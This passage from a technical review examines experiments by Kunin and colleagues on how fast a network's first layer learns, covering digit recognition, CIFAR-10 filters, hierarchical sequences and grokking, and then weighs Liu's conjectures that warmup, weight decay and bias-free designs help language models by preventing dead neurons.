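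In a ReLU network without biases, this change multiplies the first layer's gradient by α, divides the last layer's by α, and leaves the gradients of the layers between them unchanged. The first layer's weights are also α times smaller, so their directions at first change α² times as fast. The experiments therefore mainly test how fast the first layer should learn, and they provide little evidence about imbalance between the middle layers.

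There were four tests.

| Task | Network | What they measured |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing handwritten digits | LeNet-5, a small convolutional network | Changes in the neural tangent kernel, active neurons and weights |
| Classifying CIFAR-10 photographs | A small residual network | Smoothness of the first layer's filters |
| Classifying sequences built from hierarchical rules | Three hidden layers of 64 neurons | Accuracy for different amounts of training data |
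| Modular arithmetic | A transformer with one layer | Steps needed to reach 99 per cent accuracy on new examples |

On the digits, averaged over eight runs, changes in the kernel went together with changes in which neurons were active, not with how far the weights moved. This matches the one-neuron theory, in which a short weight vector w can rotate through a large angle while moving only a small distance. The result also helps distinguish that theory from its linear version, which predicts that a large positive imbalance makes training lazy.

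For the photographs, Kunin and colleagues enlarged the filters from 3 × 3 to 15 × 15 pixels to make any patterns easy to see, and switched off weight decay. Image networks often learn smooth filters that detect edges. According to the main text, speeding up the first layer improved this pattern, while all the networks reached similar accuracy. The supporting material is inconsistent. It says networks with small initial weights learned smoother filters, which fits the main text, but it labels those networks α < 1, which by the stated definition would mean larger weights. The direction of the effect is therefore less certain here than in the other tests.

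The hierarchical task uses artificial data generated by known rules. Each of eight classes can appear as any of four pairs of symbols, each of those symbols can appear as any of four pairs at the next level, and so on for three levels, which produces a sequence of eight symbols. The 96 rules generate 131,072 sequences, so a network that discovers the rules needs far fewer examples than one that memorizes sequences. Kunin and colleagues tried six values of α from 0.03 to 10, with six random seeds each, and tested on 20,000 new sequences. The network needed fewer training examples when its first layer learned faster, and more when it learned more slowly.

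Networks trained on modular arithmetic often memorize the training examples long before they answer new ones correctly, a delay called *grokking*. Kunin and colleagues divided only the transformer's embedding weights by α. These weights turn each symbol and position into a vector and make up less than 6 per cent of the total. In runs of up to 30,000 steps from five random starts, smaller embedding weights shortened the delay considerably. The fastest runs also used a suitable scale for the network's output.

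These results are good evidence that how fast the first layer learns matters in deep networks, and that the one-neuron model gets the direction of the effect right. They don't test the model's quantitative predictions. The theory doesn't give the best value of α for any of these networks, and Kunin and colleagues show most effect sizes only in graphs. They also don't report tuning the learning rate separately for each α. A standard network with a better learning rate for its first layer might therefore close much of the gap, which would support the claim about speed but make the starting imbalance less important.

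Kunin and colleagues acknowledge that their theory also leaves out the finite steps and random batches that these experiments used.

### Liu's conjectures about language models

The largest extrapolation is from one neuron to a language model. Liu suggests that several common training techniques may work partly by keeping neurons from becoming permanently dead or always active. These are conjectures, and Liu's experiments don't include a language model.

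The conjecture about *warmup*, which starts training with a low learning rate and raises it gradually, has a clear mechanism. In one of Liu's runs, too high a learning rate killed the neuron early. If the same thing happens in a language model, warmup should leave fewer dead neurons.

Weight decay is a less likely remedy, because on its own it seldom revives a dead neuron. If it shrinks the neuron's weights w and bias b by the same percentage at every step, w·x + b keeps its sign on every input, so the neuron stays dead. If it shrinks only w, as is common, the neuron can recover only if b is positive, in which case w·x eventually becomes too small to cancel b on some input. Weight decay might still prevent deaths by keeping live neurons away from extreme values.

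Liu also notes that some language models have no biases, and suggests that this may help because a drifting bias can push a neuron out of its useful range. Removing b forces the neuron's boundary to pass through the origin, but the neuron can still be outside its useful range if the data are off-centre. Liu therefore mentions centring and normalizing the data as related techniques, which makes sense because the boundary's position matters only relative to the data.

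Liu's examples also include mixture-of-experts models, which send each input to only a few of many subnetworks. Designers add balancing rules so that every subnetwork receives some inputs. The analogy to dead neurons is close here, because a subnetwork that receives no inputs gets no gradient from the loss either.

The main obstacle to the conjectures about neurons is the activation function. Lebeurrier and colleagues point out that transformers now commonly use smooth activations or gated units. These rarely have a gradient of exactly zero over a whole region. Liu's own SiLU neuron recovered, though slowly. In such models, the danger would be that neurons learn very slowly, rather than that they die permanently.

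Many neurons die in sparse autoencoders, but these differ from language models in architecture and training objective. One could test the warmup conjecture directly by training the same language model with and without warmup, counting the neurons that respond to almost no inputs, and checking whether reviving them removes the advantage of warmup.
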